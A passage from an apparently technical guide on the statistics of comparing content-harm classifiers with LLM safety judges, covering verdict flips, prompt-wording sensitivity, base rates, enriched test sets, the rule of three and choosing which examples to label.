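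A language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, so identical calls should give identical verdicts, but in practice some verdicts still flip. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably occur because the provider's hardware processes many customers' requests together and rounds numbers slightly differently from one batch to the next.

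*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured flips on a safety task. The judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answered safe or unsafe. The first column of figures shows how often two identical calls at temperature 0 disagreed.

| Judge | Flips between identical calls | Extra flips when the policy is reworded | Flips when a strict policy becomes lenient |
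|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |

McNemar's test on one call per text needs no correction for flips in the judge's verdicts, provided that flips on different texts are independent. Suppose the judge in the running example flips on 5% of harmful texts. As with two checkpoints, the variance on each text is half the disagreement rate, or 0.025. On 343 harmful examples, the judge's measured recall would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from one complete rerun to the next. The recall gap's standard error of 1.8 points already includes this variation, because some disagreements between the classifier and the judge come from these flips. A training seed is different because it can raise or lower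 a checkpoint's recall on all texts together.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that changes in verdicts also cancelled out in a test of answer quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline ten times, and changed its verdict on about 5% of the comparisons. No rerun changed any model's overall result against the baseline from a win to a loss or the reverse. Most of the uncertainty in the ranking came from the limited number of test questions. The changes cancelled out less completely for two Claude Sonnet judges, which reshuffled their top three or top five models in about half of the pairs of reruns.

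Averaging the judge's score on each text over several calls can reduce the number of labels needed, but not by much. In the running example, three calls per text reduce the requirement from 338 harmful examples to about 285, and unlimited calls would reduce it to about 260. At Claude Haiku's flip rate of 0.7%, unlimited calls would reduce it by only 11 examples.

Taking a majority vote over several calls changes the judge's verdicts, so it creates a different system. A vote of three is right 90% of the time on a text that the judge gets right on 80% of calls, but only 22% of the time on a text that it gets right on 30% of calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the accuracy of a vote depends on whether the calls lean towards the correct answer. They often do. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), which isn't about harm, a vote of three was more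 accurate than a single run on average, and for two models it beat even the best single run. A team that will use one call per text in production should therefore test single calls, not a vote of three.

### When a low flip rate is misleading

A judge can be unreliable despite a low flip rate if nearly all its verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge always labels 98% of texts harmless and labels the other 2% at random, with even odds. The flip rate between two runs is only 1%, but each text the judge flags has a 50% chance of being cleared on the next run.

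Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found this pattern when they gave judges reworded versions of the same response. They didn't repeat identical calls, so their figures aren't call-to-call flip rates. On responses about finance and other regulated fields, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts agreed across rewordings 98.9% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was only 0.13. Verdicts on translated responses were also generally steadier for violence and other overt harms than for regulated advice. A team should therefore measure flips separately on harmful and harmless examples, and for each kind of harm it cares about.

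### The wording of the prompt

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested 12 prompts on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt had the judge either break a response into separate claims or give a single overall assessment, and used either an expert persona or neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. The judge assessed six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.

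The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. For GPT-4.1 the range was only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from the prompt's phrasing, with much less from the persona or the claim-by-claim method. DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% when a neutral prompt asked the judge to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when another asked it to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content". Changes in the judge's verdicts between repeated calls can't explain gaps this large on 400 responses.

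The prompt also changed some rankings. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some prompts and less harmful with others, but DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with all 12.

Copyright requests account for most of the effect. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, and none for harassment. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could account for about 10 of those 12 points. A team that screens for violence or cybercrime would probably see much smaller effects. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

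Weng and colleagues measured how often rewording a safety policy changes a judge's verdicts. They changed the policy's syntax, substituted synonyms or moved its exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that each version kept its meaning. They then subtracted the rate at which verdicts flipped between identical calls. Three of the four smaller judges still had extra flips, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect, 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model they tested, had none. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest extra flips of the four smaller judges to the most, so a team has to run this check on its own policy.

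When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Alloula and colleagues had found that judges mostly kept to the same standard when the policy changed. The results may differ because Weng's policies included instructions on which verdict to give in doubtful cases. Editing a judge's policy can change its verdicts, but the team still has to test each edit.

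Other evidence suggests that wording matters less than the choice of model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 prompt-response pairs from a safety benchmark with three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the measured safety rate, and wording for less than 0.5%. But another 12.4% came from wording effects that differed between judges. These effects partly cancel when three judges are averaged, but could not cancel in Zhang's study, which used one judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which isn't about harm, also found that the effect of a prompting strategy depended more on the judge than on the strategy. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore do badly on another.

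### How many texts a wording check takes

To plan a test for extra flips, Weng and colleagues use the formula

n = ( 1.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀) ) + 0.84 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ) )² / δ²

where p₀ is the flip rate between identical calls, δ is the number of extra flips to detect, and p₁ = p₀ + δ. With an assumed p₀ of 5%, detecting 5 points of extra flips with 80% power takes 185 texts, and detecting 3 points takes 477. At the lowest and highest flip rates in their table, 0.7% and 6.8%, detecting 5 points takes about 50 and 230 texts.

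These texts don't need reference labels, because a flip is a difference between two of the judge's own verdicts. The formula treats p₀ as known, but a team has to estimate it from a few repeated calls. If flips from rewording were unrelated to flips between identical calls, the requirement with three calls per text would rise from 185 to about 280. In practice, the same borderline texts tend to flip in both cases, which lowers the requirement, and Weng and colleagues consider their figures conservative.

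Extra flips don't necessarily change accuracy, since a new prompt can correct as many verdicts as it makes wrong. To find out whether recall has changed, the team needs to run both prompts on labelled examples and compare the results with McNemar's test.

### Changes of model version

When Weng and colleagues later repeated some of their measurements, the share of Claude Haiku's verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies had fallen from 32% to 24%, and DeepSeek's from 70.5% to 62%. These drops are larger than the measured call-to-call flips would normally produce. Weng and colleagues suggest that the providers may have updated the models.

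More calls or more prompts can't average out differences between model versions, because the team doesn't have a random sample of future versions to test. Messing therefore treats prompts as a sample but the model as a fixed choice. The team should report the model version and the date with any result about a judge, and test again when the version changes.

A team that has kept its test set needs no new labels for the retest and can compare the old and new versions as it would any two systems. It should save the old version's verdicts in advance, because it may not be able to run that version again. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the provider withdrew the older one during the study.

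### Putting prompts into the comparison

If the team has chosen one prompt and will use it unchanged, variation between prompts doesn't matter. The team can compare the judge with a classifier checkpoint using McNemar's test and Connor's formula, and the result applies to that prompt on that model version.

A claim that a classifier beats prompted judging in general needs several prompts, just as a claim about a training recipe needs several runs. The variance formula has the same form as for training runs, with V prompts in place of S runs and a new term for R calls per prompt on each text:

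variance = σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(example)/n + σ²(interaction)/(nV) + σ²(call)/(nVR)

The number of calls appears only in the last term. If recall varies as much between prompts as between training runs, the team needs as many prompts as it would need runs, and the same number of labels. If the claim also covers a training recipe, both kinds of variation count. With five runs, five prompts and a standard deviation of 2 points both between runs and between prompts, the study needs up to about 680 harmful examples.

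A general claim would be almost impossible to establish if wording effects were as large as the worst in Zhang's study, where DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful verdicts had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the 12 prompts. If recall varied that much, detecting a 5-point gap would take at least 25 prompts, even with unlimited labels. Much of this variation is in how strict the judge is, so comparing systems at the same false-positive rate should reduce it, if the judge provides a score.

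The prompts should be a fair sample of what a competent team might write. Messing requires them all to share a task, rubric and answer format, since otherwise they measure different things. Several people writing independently from one policy would probably produce a more realistic range of prompts than one person rephrasing a single prompt.

Messing's cost estimates also support varying the prompts and judges rather than repeating calls. Three prompts and three judges, with one call per combination, cut the standard error by 49% compared with one prompt and one judge, at 9 times the cost. Five prompts and three judges, with eight calls per combination, cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one prompt and one judge.

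### Unreadable verdicts

Judges sometimes return no usable verdict. In Zhang's study, 4.6% of the replies were unreadable. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash returned so many unreadable replies that its rate of extra flips could be from 7.6% to 26.6%, depending on how they were counted. Leaving out the texts that got unreadable replies may make the judge look better than it would in production, where the team must still handle those texts. The team should decide in advance whether an unreadable reply counts as a flag, and use the same rule in the test and in production.

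### A tuned classifier against an untuned judge

Many studies compare a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples with a judge that has not been tuned. Gao, for instance, did not tune the judges' prompt. Such a comparison is fair if it matches the team's real choice, for example between an existing classifier and a judge that nobody plans to tune. It can't show that classifiers are better than judges when both make good use of the same labels.

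The team should use labelled data to tune the judge's prompt as well as to train the classifier. It can try several prompts on labelled development examples, keep the best, and then compare the judge with the classifier on the test set. The development examples can come from the classifier's training data, so tuning needs no extra labels. Each judge needs its own tuning because the best wording differs between models. The team should report how many prompts it tried and how many labels it used.

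Choosing the better of two prompts takes fewer labels than showing that it is better. Suppose one prompt's recall is 5 points higher than another's, and the two disagree on 10% of harmful texts. With 100 harmful development examples, the better prompt scores higher about 95% of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes 312 harmful examples.

The team should not choose the prompt on the test set. If 12 prompts are equally good and each pair disagrees on 10% of harmful texts, the highest-scoring one will score about 2 points above its true recall on 343 examples by chance. In the running example, this would shrink the classifier's apparent lead from 5 points to 3. A team that wanted the classifier to win could instead report the lowest-scoring prompt. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which choosing the model and prompt to get a desired result could reverse the direction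 of 68% of statistically significant effects.

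## Rare harms and the number of examples to collect

On most services nearly all texts are harmless, so people may have to read tens of thousands to find the 343 harmful examples that the running example needs. The number they must read depends on the base rate, the share of texts in the population that are harmful. The base rate also affects accuracy and precision so strongly that a filter can score well on a test set and still raise mostly false alarms in use.

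### Dividing by the base rate

Buderer published the standard formula in 1996, for studies that measure how well one medical test detects a disease. It takes the usual sample size for a proportion and divides it by the base rate, π:

texts to collect = z² × recall × (1 − recall) / (E² × π)

As before, E is the margin of error. To measure a recall of 90% to within 5 points, a team needs 139 harmful examples. At a base rate of 1%, it has to label about 13,900 random texts to find them. For the false-positive rate, the formula uses that rate in place of recall and 1 − π in place of π.

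Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, advise calculating the total sample size needed for sensitivity (recall) and for specificity, then using the larger one if both measures matter equally. When harm is rare, recall almost always requires the larger sample. The 13,900 texts include about 13,760 harmless ones, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

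Buderer's formula uses the simple confidence interval, so it gives slightly too few examples. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* (Domingo, Satyagraha and colleagues, 2013) lists 158 cases for the same target of 90% to within 5 points, 19 more than the formula gives. The wider exact interval would require about that many more. The approximation is worse for very low false-positive rates, according to the *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute. For measuring the judge's 0.5% false-positive rate to within half a point, the formula gives 765 harmless examples, on which the judge would raise only about four false alarms.

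Malhotra and Indrayan also point out that the formula isn't for testing a difference. A team comparing two systems should use Connor's formula and then divide the result by the base rate in the same way. The next table shows this calculation for the 343 harmful and 3,450 harmless examples that the running example needs.

| Base rate | Random texts for 343 harmful | Random texts for 3,450 harmless |
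|---|---|---|
| 50% | 686 | 6,900 |
| 10% | 3,430 | 3,830 |
| 1% | 34,300 | 3,480 |
| 0.1% | 343,000 | 3,450 |

These totals are averages. A random sample of 34,300 texts will contain fewer than 343 harmful ones about half the time, and the team would need about 37,400 to be 95% sure of getting enough. It's simpler to keep labelling until the team has found 343 harmful texts. That stopping point doesn't depend on either system's verdicts, so it doesn't favour either system.

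The totals are also for all types of harm combined. If 1% of texts are harmful and a tenth of those involve self-harm, then 0.1% of all texts involve self-harm, and a separate comparison on self-harm takes 343,000 random texts.

### Why accuracy says little

The table shows the errors that the two systems in the running example would make on 100,000 random texts at a base rate of 1%. The last column shows the errors of a system that never flags anything.

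| | Classifier | Judge | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts missed, of 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Harmless texts flagged, of 99,000 | 990 | 495 | 0 |
| Total errors | 1,090 | 645 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The classifier is less accurate than no filter at all. The judge is the most accurate of the three, although it misses 50% more harmful texts than the classifier. At a base rate of 50%, the same classifier is more accurate than the same judge (94.5% compared with 92.3%), and the two are equally accurate at a base rate of about 9%.

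A study can have enough texts to find a significant difference in accuracy but too few harmful ones to compare recall. With about 4,750 random texts, a team would have 80% power to find the judge significantly more accurate. Only about 48 of those texts would be harmful, and the classifier would typically catch two or three more of them than the judge.

Accuracy gives a missed threat and a flagged joke the same weight, but few teams would consider them equally bad. Per 100,000 texts, the classifier catches 50 more harmful ones than the judge and raises 495 more false alarms. The classifier is better if one miss does more damage than about 10 false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is better only if a miss does more damage than about 100 false alarms, because there are fewer harmful texts to catch and about as many harmless ones to flag by mistake.

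### Precision by Bayes' rule

Precision depends on the base rate too. Bayes' rule gives it from recall, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the base rate:

precision = π × recall / ( π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR )

Precision is the share of all texts that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier's precision is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or 47.6%.

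| Base rate | Classifier's precision | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

On a balanced test set, the two systems look equally precise. When only 1% of examples are harmful, more than half of the classifier's flags are false alarms, compared with just over a third of the judge's.

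At low base rates, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. *The First Positive* gives the extreme example of a disease that affects 1 person in 250,000. A test that catches every case and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 100%. If it raises one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, its precision drops to 4.9%. If it also misses a tenth of cases, precision drops only to 4.5%.

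The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% on Gao's 596 responses, 45% of which were harmful. By the same arithmetic, its precision would be about 6% if only 1% of responses were harmful and its recall (97%) and false-positive rate (16%) stayed the same. It would probably do better than that on real traffic, because the harmless responses in Gao's set were all answers to harmful requests, and ordinary conversation should be easier to recognize as harmless.

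### Base rates measured on ChatGPT

Companies rarely publish how common harmful texts are. One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which describes changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that 0.15% of users in a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These messages are signs of distress and not harmful in the way a threat is, but detecting them poses the same statistical problem because they are also rare.

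Suppose the classifier and judge in the running example screened individual messages for signs of psychosis or mania, with the same error rates as before. In every million messages, 100 would show such signs, so a random sample would need 3.43 million messages to include 343 that do. In each million, the classifier would catch 90 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, and the judge would catch 85 and raise about 5,000.

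A precision of 1% is too low to act on the flags automatically, but it may be good enough for the first stage of a system like OpenAI's, in which a fast classifier picks out messages for a slower model to examine. The slower model would examine only about 1% of the traffic.

Whether each verdict covers one message or a user's whole week of conversation matters as much as the base rate. If each system gave one verdict per user per week and looked for suicidal intent, the base rate would be 0.15%. The team would need about 229,000 random users to find 343 with signs of it, and precision would be 12% for the classifier and 20% for the judge. But a system that checks each message separately has many chances to raise a false alarm about the same person. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, about 40% of users who sent 50 harmless messages would have at least one message flagged.

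Base rates this low are hard to measure. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 10 that show signs. If it contained exactly 10, the 95% interval for the true rate would be 0.005% to 0.018%, and the team would estimate that it needs between about 1.9 million and 7.2 million messages. The classifier would give a worse estimate of the rate, because it would flag 1% of messages even if none showed any signs.

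### What enrichment changes

Few teams can label 34,300 texts, let alone millions. The usual solution is to enrich the test set, giving it a larger share of harmful examples than the population has. In the running example, the team can test both differences with 3,793 labelled examples, of which 343 are harmful and 3,450 are harmless.

Recall and the false-positive rate survive enrichment because each uses only one group of examples, but every measure that mixes the groups changes.

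| Measure | Classifier at 50% | Judge at 50% | Classifier at 1% | Judge at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 99.4% | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 91.6% | 62.3% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Kappa with the reference labels | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The classifier leads on F1, accuracy and kappa at 50% prevalence, and the judge leads on all three at 1%. A ranking by F1 on a balanced test set therefore applies to a balanced population, which hardly any real service has. Eisenberg (1995) gave doctors the same warning about accuracy and precision in *Accuracy and predictive values*.

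The team can recompute these measures for any base rate from recall and the false-positive rate, but the results depend on how precisely the false-positive rate was measured. Suppose the test set is balanced and the classifier flags 3 of the 343 harmless examples. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 0.3% to 2.5%, so even if its recall is exactly 90%, its precision at a base rate of 1% could be anywhere from 26% to 75%. With 35 false alarms on 3,450 harmless examples, that range narrows to between 39% and 55%. A balanced test set is a poor choice for a filter meant to catch rare harms, because it uses half the labels on harmful examples and leaves too few harmless ones to estimate precision well.

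### When enrichment misleads

Enrichment works only if the added harmful examples are typical of real ones. Teams often write these examples themselves, generate them with a language model or take them from a public benchmark. Examples from these sources tend to be blatant, but real ones may not be. OpenAI describes signs of risk in ChatGPT conversations as subtle, spread over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk.

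Suppose that 40% of real harmful texts are blatant and 60% are subtle. The classifier catches 99% of the blatant ones and 84% of the subtle ones, and the judge catches 97% and 77%. Their recalls on real traffic are then 90% and 85%, as in the running example. On a test set in which 90% of the harmful examples are blatant, the recalls would be 97.5% and 95%. Both systems would look better than they are, and the gap between them would shrink from 5 points to 2.5. Collecting more examples with the same mix would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the bias.

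Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, because a test usually detects advanced disease more easily than early disease. In its guidance, NIVEDI asks researchers who enrich a sample to say so and acknowledge the effect.

The choice of harmless test examples can make a classifier's estimated precision too high or too low. Suppose that 5% of harmless traffic looks harmful at first sight, such as crime fiction or questions about drug doses, and that the classifier flags 10.5% of these difficult texts and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is then the usual 1%, and its precision at a base rate of 1% is 48%. If the test set contained none of the difficult texts, the team would measure a false-positive rate of 0.5% and calculate a precision of 65%. If all the harmless examples were difficult, the team would calculate a precision of 8%.

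Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is a good reason not to treat either benchmark as a sample of traffic. As Kaur acknowledges, it doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because the chatbot collection records mostly ordinary use and no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

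The safest source of harmful examples is the service's own traffic. To find them without reading everything, the team has to choose which texts to label. If it chooses them using a system's own flags, the measured recall will be wrong unless the team corrects for this by weighting. A partial check that takes less work is to label a few thousand random texts and see whether both systems perform about as well on the harmful ones as on the enriched set. At a base rate of 1%, 5,000 random texts contain about 50 harmful ones. That is enough to notice a recall of 75% when recall on the enriched set was 97%, but not to measure a difference of a few percentage points.

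### When a system makes no mistakes

For the gravest harms, a team may want to show that a classifier almost never misses. Suppose the classifier catches all n harmful examples in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

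For p = 1%, n is ln 0.05/ln 0.99, which rounds up to 299. A classifier that catches all of 299 harmful examples therefore has a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

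The bound is easy to calculate, but using it takes a lot of data when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, the team would need about 29,900 random texts to find 299 harmful examples. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 harmful examples with no misses, which means collecting about 300,000 random texts.

A classifier also has to miss far fewer than 1% of harmful texts to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 0.5% would catch all 299 only 22% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. The team can allow for one or two misses by planning a larger test, but it has to fix the size in advance. To support the same claim of at most 1%, it needs 473 examples if it allows one miss and 628 if it allows two.

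Kaur applies the rule to tests of chatbots, counting harmful responses instead of missed texts. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and a model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts like these would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses on the whole test. Kaur adds that many benchmarks reuse a few templates, so finding no harmful responses is weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests.

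Kaur also distinguishes bounding one system's error rate from comparing two systems. A set of 299 examples can bound an error rate at 1%, but detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 examples for each system if they are tested on separate sets. Testing both on the same examples reduces this to about 1,570 in the best case, when the better system makes no errors that the other avoids. A team with a few hundred examples of a grave harm may therefore be able to show that two systems both have low error rates, but have far too few examples to show which is better.

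The rule of three also applies to false alarms. With a recall of 90%, a classifier for the ChatGPT messages would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its flags to be correct. To show that the rate is no higher, the team would need to test about 33,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. It would also need very accurate labels, because a handful of harmful messages wrongly marked as harmless would ruin the result.

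A bound of this kind is a worst case, and it can mislead when a team uses it in another formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can be counterproductive. Suppose a judge with a recall of 85% flags none of 1,000 harmless examples, and the base rate is 0.1%. Its estimated precision is 100% if the team takes the false-positive rate as zero and 22% if the team takes the upper bound of 0.3%, and neither estimate is sensible.

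A Bayesian calculation avoids both extremes. It starts from a prior, a distribution of the rates that seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the result. But here even supposedly neutral priors give different estimates. A uniform prior gives an average false-positive rate of 0.10%, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.05%. With these rates, Bayes' rule gives precisions of 46% and 63%. The paper recommends a prior based on real information. A team could use the false-positive rates of earlier versions of the judge, and should report the whole range of plausible values with the estimate.

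### Revising the target partway through

Overestimating the base rate can leave a study with too few harmful examples. If a team expects 1% of texts to be harmful and labels 34,300 random texts, but the true rate is 0.5%, it will find about 172 harmful texts instead of 343. The study's power to detect the difference in recall then drops from 80% to about 50%.

Medical researchers guard against this by re-estimating the sample size midway through a study. McCray and colleagues did so in their study of pancreatic cancer scans. Of the first 187 patients, 82 (44%) had cancer, compared with the expected 47%, and the procedures disagreed on only 6 of those 82. They revised the target to 275 patients, less than half the 598 needed in the worst case.

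In McCray and colleagues' simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% after such a revision. The timing of the check mostly affected the accuracy of the new target. When they checked after 50 patients instead of 200, the revised targets varied about twice as much from one simulated study to the next. They suggest checking at the smallest number the study could need, since the team must collect that many anyway. In the running example, that is 155 harmful examples, the number needed if the classifier catches everything the judge does.

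Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, reanalysed the same cancer study with a different method. They started from a target of 133 patients and revised it to 200. Part of the saving comes from setting the power of the recall test and the false-positive-rate test so that both need the same total number of patients. Giving each test about 89% power, for an overall 80%, wastes labels when one group of examples is plentiful.

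In the running example, with a base rate of 1%, the 34,300 random texts that contain 343 harmful ones also contain almost 34,000 harmless ones, about ten times as many as the false-positive comparison requires. That comparison therefore has almost 100% power, so 343 harmful examples are enough for an 80% chance of detecting both differences. The team would need 450 if the two comparisons had equal power.

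With an enriched set, the team can choose the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, and the number of harmless examples becomes the main constraint. If every label costs the same, about 670 harmful and 3,640 harmless examples give an 80% chance of detecting both differences. The total is about 4,310 labels, compared with 4,980 when both tests have equal power. If harmful examples cost much more to find, giving both tests equal power may be cheaper.

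The base rate alone is easy to check early. If 50 of the first 5,000 random texts are harmful, the 95% interval for the base rate is 0.8% to 1.3%, and the team can expect to need between 26,000 and 45,000 texts in total. It can then decide, before spending most of its budget, whether to continue with random texts or switch to enrichment.

Revising the target number of examples is safe as long as it doesn't reveal which test is ahead. Stark and colleagues caution that it is less clearly safe when the study compares precision, because an updated base rate then reveals something about the result. A team can avoid this problem by comparing recall and false-positive rates, and calculating precision only at the end.

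## Choosing which examples to label

A team that collects 34,300 random texts at a base rate of 1% can run both systems on every text, which costs little money, and ask people to label only the texts whose labels could change the result. The next table shows what the two systems in the running example would do with 100,000 random texts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the text | 820 | 198 | 1,018 |
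| Only the classifier flags it | 80 | 792 | 872 |
| Only the judge flags it | 30 | 297 | 327 |
| Neither flags it | 70 | 97,713 | 97,783 |

Before anyone labels anything, the team knows only the last column.

### Labelling only the disagreements

McNemar's test uses only the texts on which the classifier and the judge disagree, so only those 872 + 327 = 1,199 texts need labels. The classifier was right on 80 of the harmful ones and the judge on 30, while the judge was right on 792 of the harmless ones and the classifier on 297. Both differences are highly significant (z = 4.8 and z = 15).

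A study with 80% power needs even fewer labels. A random sample of 34,300 texts, 343 of them harmful, produces about 411 disagreements, of which about 38 are on harmful texts. Labelling every text would find the same 38, so labelling only the disagreements gives the same power. The other 373 disagreements are on harmless texts, and are far more than the false-positive comparison needs. An enriched test set would take 3,793 labels to test the same two differences.

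The team needs more labels as harm gets rarer, because a larger share of the texts the two systems disagree on are harmless. At a base rate of 0.1%, the team has to run both systems on 343,000 texts and label about 3,800 disagreements to find the same 38 harmful texts.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves that methods need more labels if they don't run both models on unlabelled examples. The number of labels grows by a factor of roughly one over the disagreement rate, though the proof establishes this only up to a constant. In the running example, the systems disagree on 1.2% of all texts, so the factor is about 83, which is also the ratio of 34,300 to 411.

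The drawback is that the labels are only enough to compare one pair of systems. If the team retrains the classifier, moves its threshold or rewords the judge's prompt, the systems will disagree on some texts that nobody has labelled. A team that tests five checkpoints has to label every text where at least one checkpoint disagrees with the judge.

### Labelling everything that either system flags

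Disagreements show which system has the higher recall, but not by how many percentage points, because the team doesn't know how many harmful texts there are in total. They also show that, at this base rate, the classifier raises about 10 extra false alarms for each extra harmful text it catches. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) derives a confidence interval for this ratio. Here the interval runs from about 7 to 17. If the team thinks a miss does as much damage as 50 false alarms, it can choose the classifier without knowing either system's recall.

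If the team also labels the 1,018 texts that both systems flag, it has 2,217 labels and knows that the classifier caught 900 harmful texts and the judge caught 850. The total number of harmful texts cancels out of the ratio of the two recalls, so the team can estimate that the classifier's recall is 1.06 times the judge's (95% interval 1.03 to 1.08). The team can also calculate each system's precision directly, because every flagged text has a label.

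Medical researchers use this design when the definitive test is too invasive for people who seem healthy. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used it to compare three screening tests, with a planned sample of more than 25,500. The researchers calculated ratios but reported most results as absolute measures, which are easier to interpret. They argued that absolute measures were justified because someone who tests negative on all three tests has almost no chance of having the disease.

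That reasoning is risky for harmful texts. In the running example, a text that neither system flags has only a 0.07% chance of being harmful, but there are 97,783 such texts, and together they include 7% of all the harmful texts.

### The harmful texts that neither system flags

To measure absolute recall, the team has to estimate how many harmful texts both systems missed. The true number is 70. If the team labels a random 2,000 of the 97,783 unflagged texts, almost as many labels as it has used so far, it will find 1.4 harmful ones on average. It then multiplies its count by 49 to estimate the total.

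| Harmful texts found in 2,000 | Probability | Estimated number missed by both | Classifier's recall | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0 | 97% | 91% |
| 1 | 34% | 49 | 92% | 87% |
| 2 | 24% | 98 | 88% | 83% |
| 3 | 12% | 147 | 84% | 79% |

Finding one more harmful text in the sample lowers the classifier's estimated recall by about 4 or 5 percentage points. If the team finds just one harmful text, the exact 95% interval for the number missed runs from 1 to 272, and recall could be anywhere from 75% to 97%.

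The gap between the two systems' recall depends much less on the total number of harmful texts. The classifier caught 50 more harmful texts than the judge, and dividing 50 by any total in that range gives a gap of between 4.2 and 5.4 points. Sampling error in the 50 adds more uncertainty than the choice of total does. A team that only has to choose between the two systems can therefore do without the 2,000 labels. If it has to tell a regulator what share of harmful texts its filter catches, it needs many more, because measuring the classifier's recall on these 100,000 texts to within 5 points would take about 8,000 labels on unflagged texts.

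### Verification bias and its correction

If the team calculated recall from the labelled texts alone, ignoring how it had chosen them, the result would usually be far too high. With one harmful text found among the 2,000, it would calculate 900/931, or 97%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when a system's verdict on an example affects whether that example gets a reference label.

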